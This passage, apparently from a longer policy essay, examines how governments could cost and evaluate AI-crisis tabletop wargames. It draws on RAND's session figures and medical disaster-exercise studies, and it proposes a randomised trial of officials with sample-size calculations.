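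Analysts are more likely to mistake chance for a pattern if they choose the pattern after the games. Suppose they look through 50 possible requests, and half of all groups would make each one. About three requests will appear in all four runs by chance (50 × 0.5⁴), and the analysts will naturally report those as the common findings. To avoid this, they could write down which requests they expect before the next run and count only those.

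Even perfectly independent runs would describe only what similar players do in the same game, not what a real president would do.

### Twenty-seven hours a session

According to Girven, RAND has run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or most of one person's working year. That averages about 27 player-hours a session, roughly equivalent to 13 people playing for two hours.

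Assuming an hour of a senior official's time costs $200, a session costs about $5,400 and all 52 cost about $280,000. The total leaves out travel and the work of writing scenarios, running sessions and analysing notes. It also overstates how much senior officials' time was used, because many of RAND's players were analysts.

This is a small commitment for a government, but with the same 27 hours, three lawyers could each spend a full day working out who may order a hospital to disconnect. If the ministry already knows that this is unclear, it should probably ask lawyers instead. The game is a better use of the time when nobody has noticed the question yet.

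### How an exercise can do harm

An exercise can make people more confident without making them more able. Sena, Forde and colleagues ran a two-hour session for 18 trainee doctors in New Jersey (*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 2021). Knowledge scores rose only from 63 to 64 percent, while confidence in handling a disaster rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. Everyone who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective teaching tool.

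The new confidence may have been partly justified. The session was mainly about working as a team, which a multiple-choice test can't measure, and only 13 people answered afterwards, compared with 22 before. But an official whose confidence doubles while their knowledge stays the same may be less likely to ask for help, and organisers who measure only confidence would report that result as a success.

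**Rehearsing the wrong crisis.** Manchester's staff benefited from practising for a bombing shortly before one happened. But an official who has played three games about rogue AI may mistake an ordinary software fault for a rogue AI and order a shutdown. Sena and colleagues changed the disaster between sessions, from an explosion to a building collapse, so that trainees wouldn't prepare for only one. AI exercises could likewise keep the same decision but change the cause, with criminals in one session, a faulty update in another and a rogue agent in a third.

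Players can also leave alarmed but with nothing to do about it. A player in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation discovered that no plan existed. That is useful to someone who can write one, but anyone else may just worry or support the first drastic measure proposed. The climate workshops avoided some of this because leaders spent the session trying out solutions, and they often left more hopeful. An AI exercise could reserve its last 15 minutes for each player to choose one step they have the power to take that month.

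Lessons from an exercise can be lost when the players change jobs. If a quarter of officials move each year, only about seven of a session's 13 players will still be in post after two years (0.75 squared is 0.56). Skryabina and colleagues found that the response in Manchester relied too much on experienced staff who had attended the exercises. They also note that health exercises and real incidents keep producing the same lessons, which suggests that organisations often don't act on them.

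Written instructions can help. One Manchester responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found an action card, a short list of what to do, and set up the control room. A card like that can also help a successor who has never attended an exercise.

### An evaluation that governments could run

A government could measure most of these effects with a trial about half the size of RAND's programme. For example, the organisers could divide 216 officials into 18 teams of 12, preferably with each team from a different agency or region so that teams don't pass lessons to each other. Nine teams, chosen at random, would play a two-hour exercise. The other nine would spend two hours on the same briefing and discuss it with the same expert, but without roles, turns or decisions. This would separate the effect of the game from the effect of the information. The second group could play the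 exercise after the trial.

Everyone takes a 30-minute decision task before the session, immediately afterwards and six months later. Each version describes two new incidents, one serious and one harmless. Working alone, participants write down what they would order, which legal power they would use, whom they would call and what they would want to know first. The harmless incident matters because someone who has only become more frightened will overreact to it. The order of the versions should vary between participants, in case one is easier.

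The organisers should agree on the scoring before the trial. On disputed questions, markers can reward people for noticing missing evidence and avoiding irreversible steps, rather than for choosing the organisers' favourite policy. Two markers should score each answer without knowing which group it came from. They need to practise on sample answers until they mostly agree, which would have helped in the Kriegsspiel study.

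To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a trial normally needs about 63 people in each group. But people in the same team influence one another. If this accounts for 5 percent of the variation in scores, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.55 (1 plus 11 times 0.05), to about 98. Nine teams of 12 would put 108 people in each group, leaving room for a few to drop out. The sessions and tasks would take 756 hours, compared with more than 1,400 for RAND's programme. The trial could easily miss smaller gains like those from the climate role play. Detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 270 people in each group.

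A follow-up after six months is realistic. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* describes an exercise on children's emergencies whose organisers surveyed participants after one month and again after six. In the AI trial, the organisers should also give the task to anyone who has replaced a player. If the replacements do no better than the comparison group, the players probably didn't pass on what they learned before they left.

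At the end of each session, the players and the comparison group each list what their agency should change. Each recommendation needs a named owner, a deadline and a description of what would count as finished, such as "the duty officer has a signed order form". Someone from outside the agency checks the evidence after six months. Before the exercise, the organisers should also find out what each agency already plans to change, or the exercise will get credit for work that would have happened anyway. If the players' agencies carry out eight of 20 recommendations and the comparison agencies carry out seven of 20, the exercise has added very little, and reporting only that 40 percent of recommendations were implemented would overstate its effect.

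*Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making* suggests another check that doesn't depend on surveys. Its researchers worked with more than 1,500 leaders and planned to compare their public statements and actions before and after they used the simulator. Researchers could similarly compare officials' speeches, budget requests and draft rules before and after an AI wargame, although much of what security officials do is secret.

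Organisers can prepare to learn from a real crisis. The agencies in the trial could agree to record when they first hear of an AI-enabled attack, when the news reaches someone with the authority to act, and when that person gives an order. Attacks rose in autumn 2026, so some agencies would probably have an incident to compare within a year or two. Logged times would be better evidence than the memories researchers had to rely on after Manchester.

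There are too few ministers for a trial like this, and they would be the hardest to persuade to take a test. Their deputies and senior advisers could take part instead. A small country might not have 216 suitable officials either, but several governments could run the trial together. Germany, the Netherlands and France have already used the same scenario.
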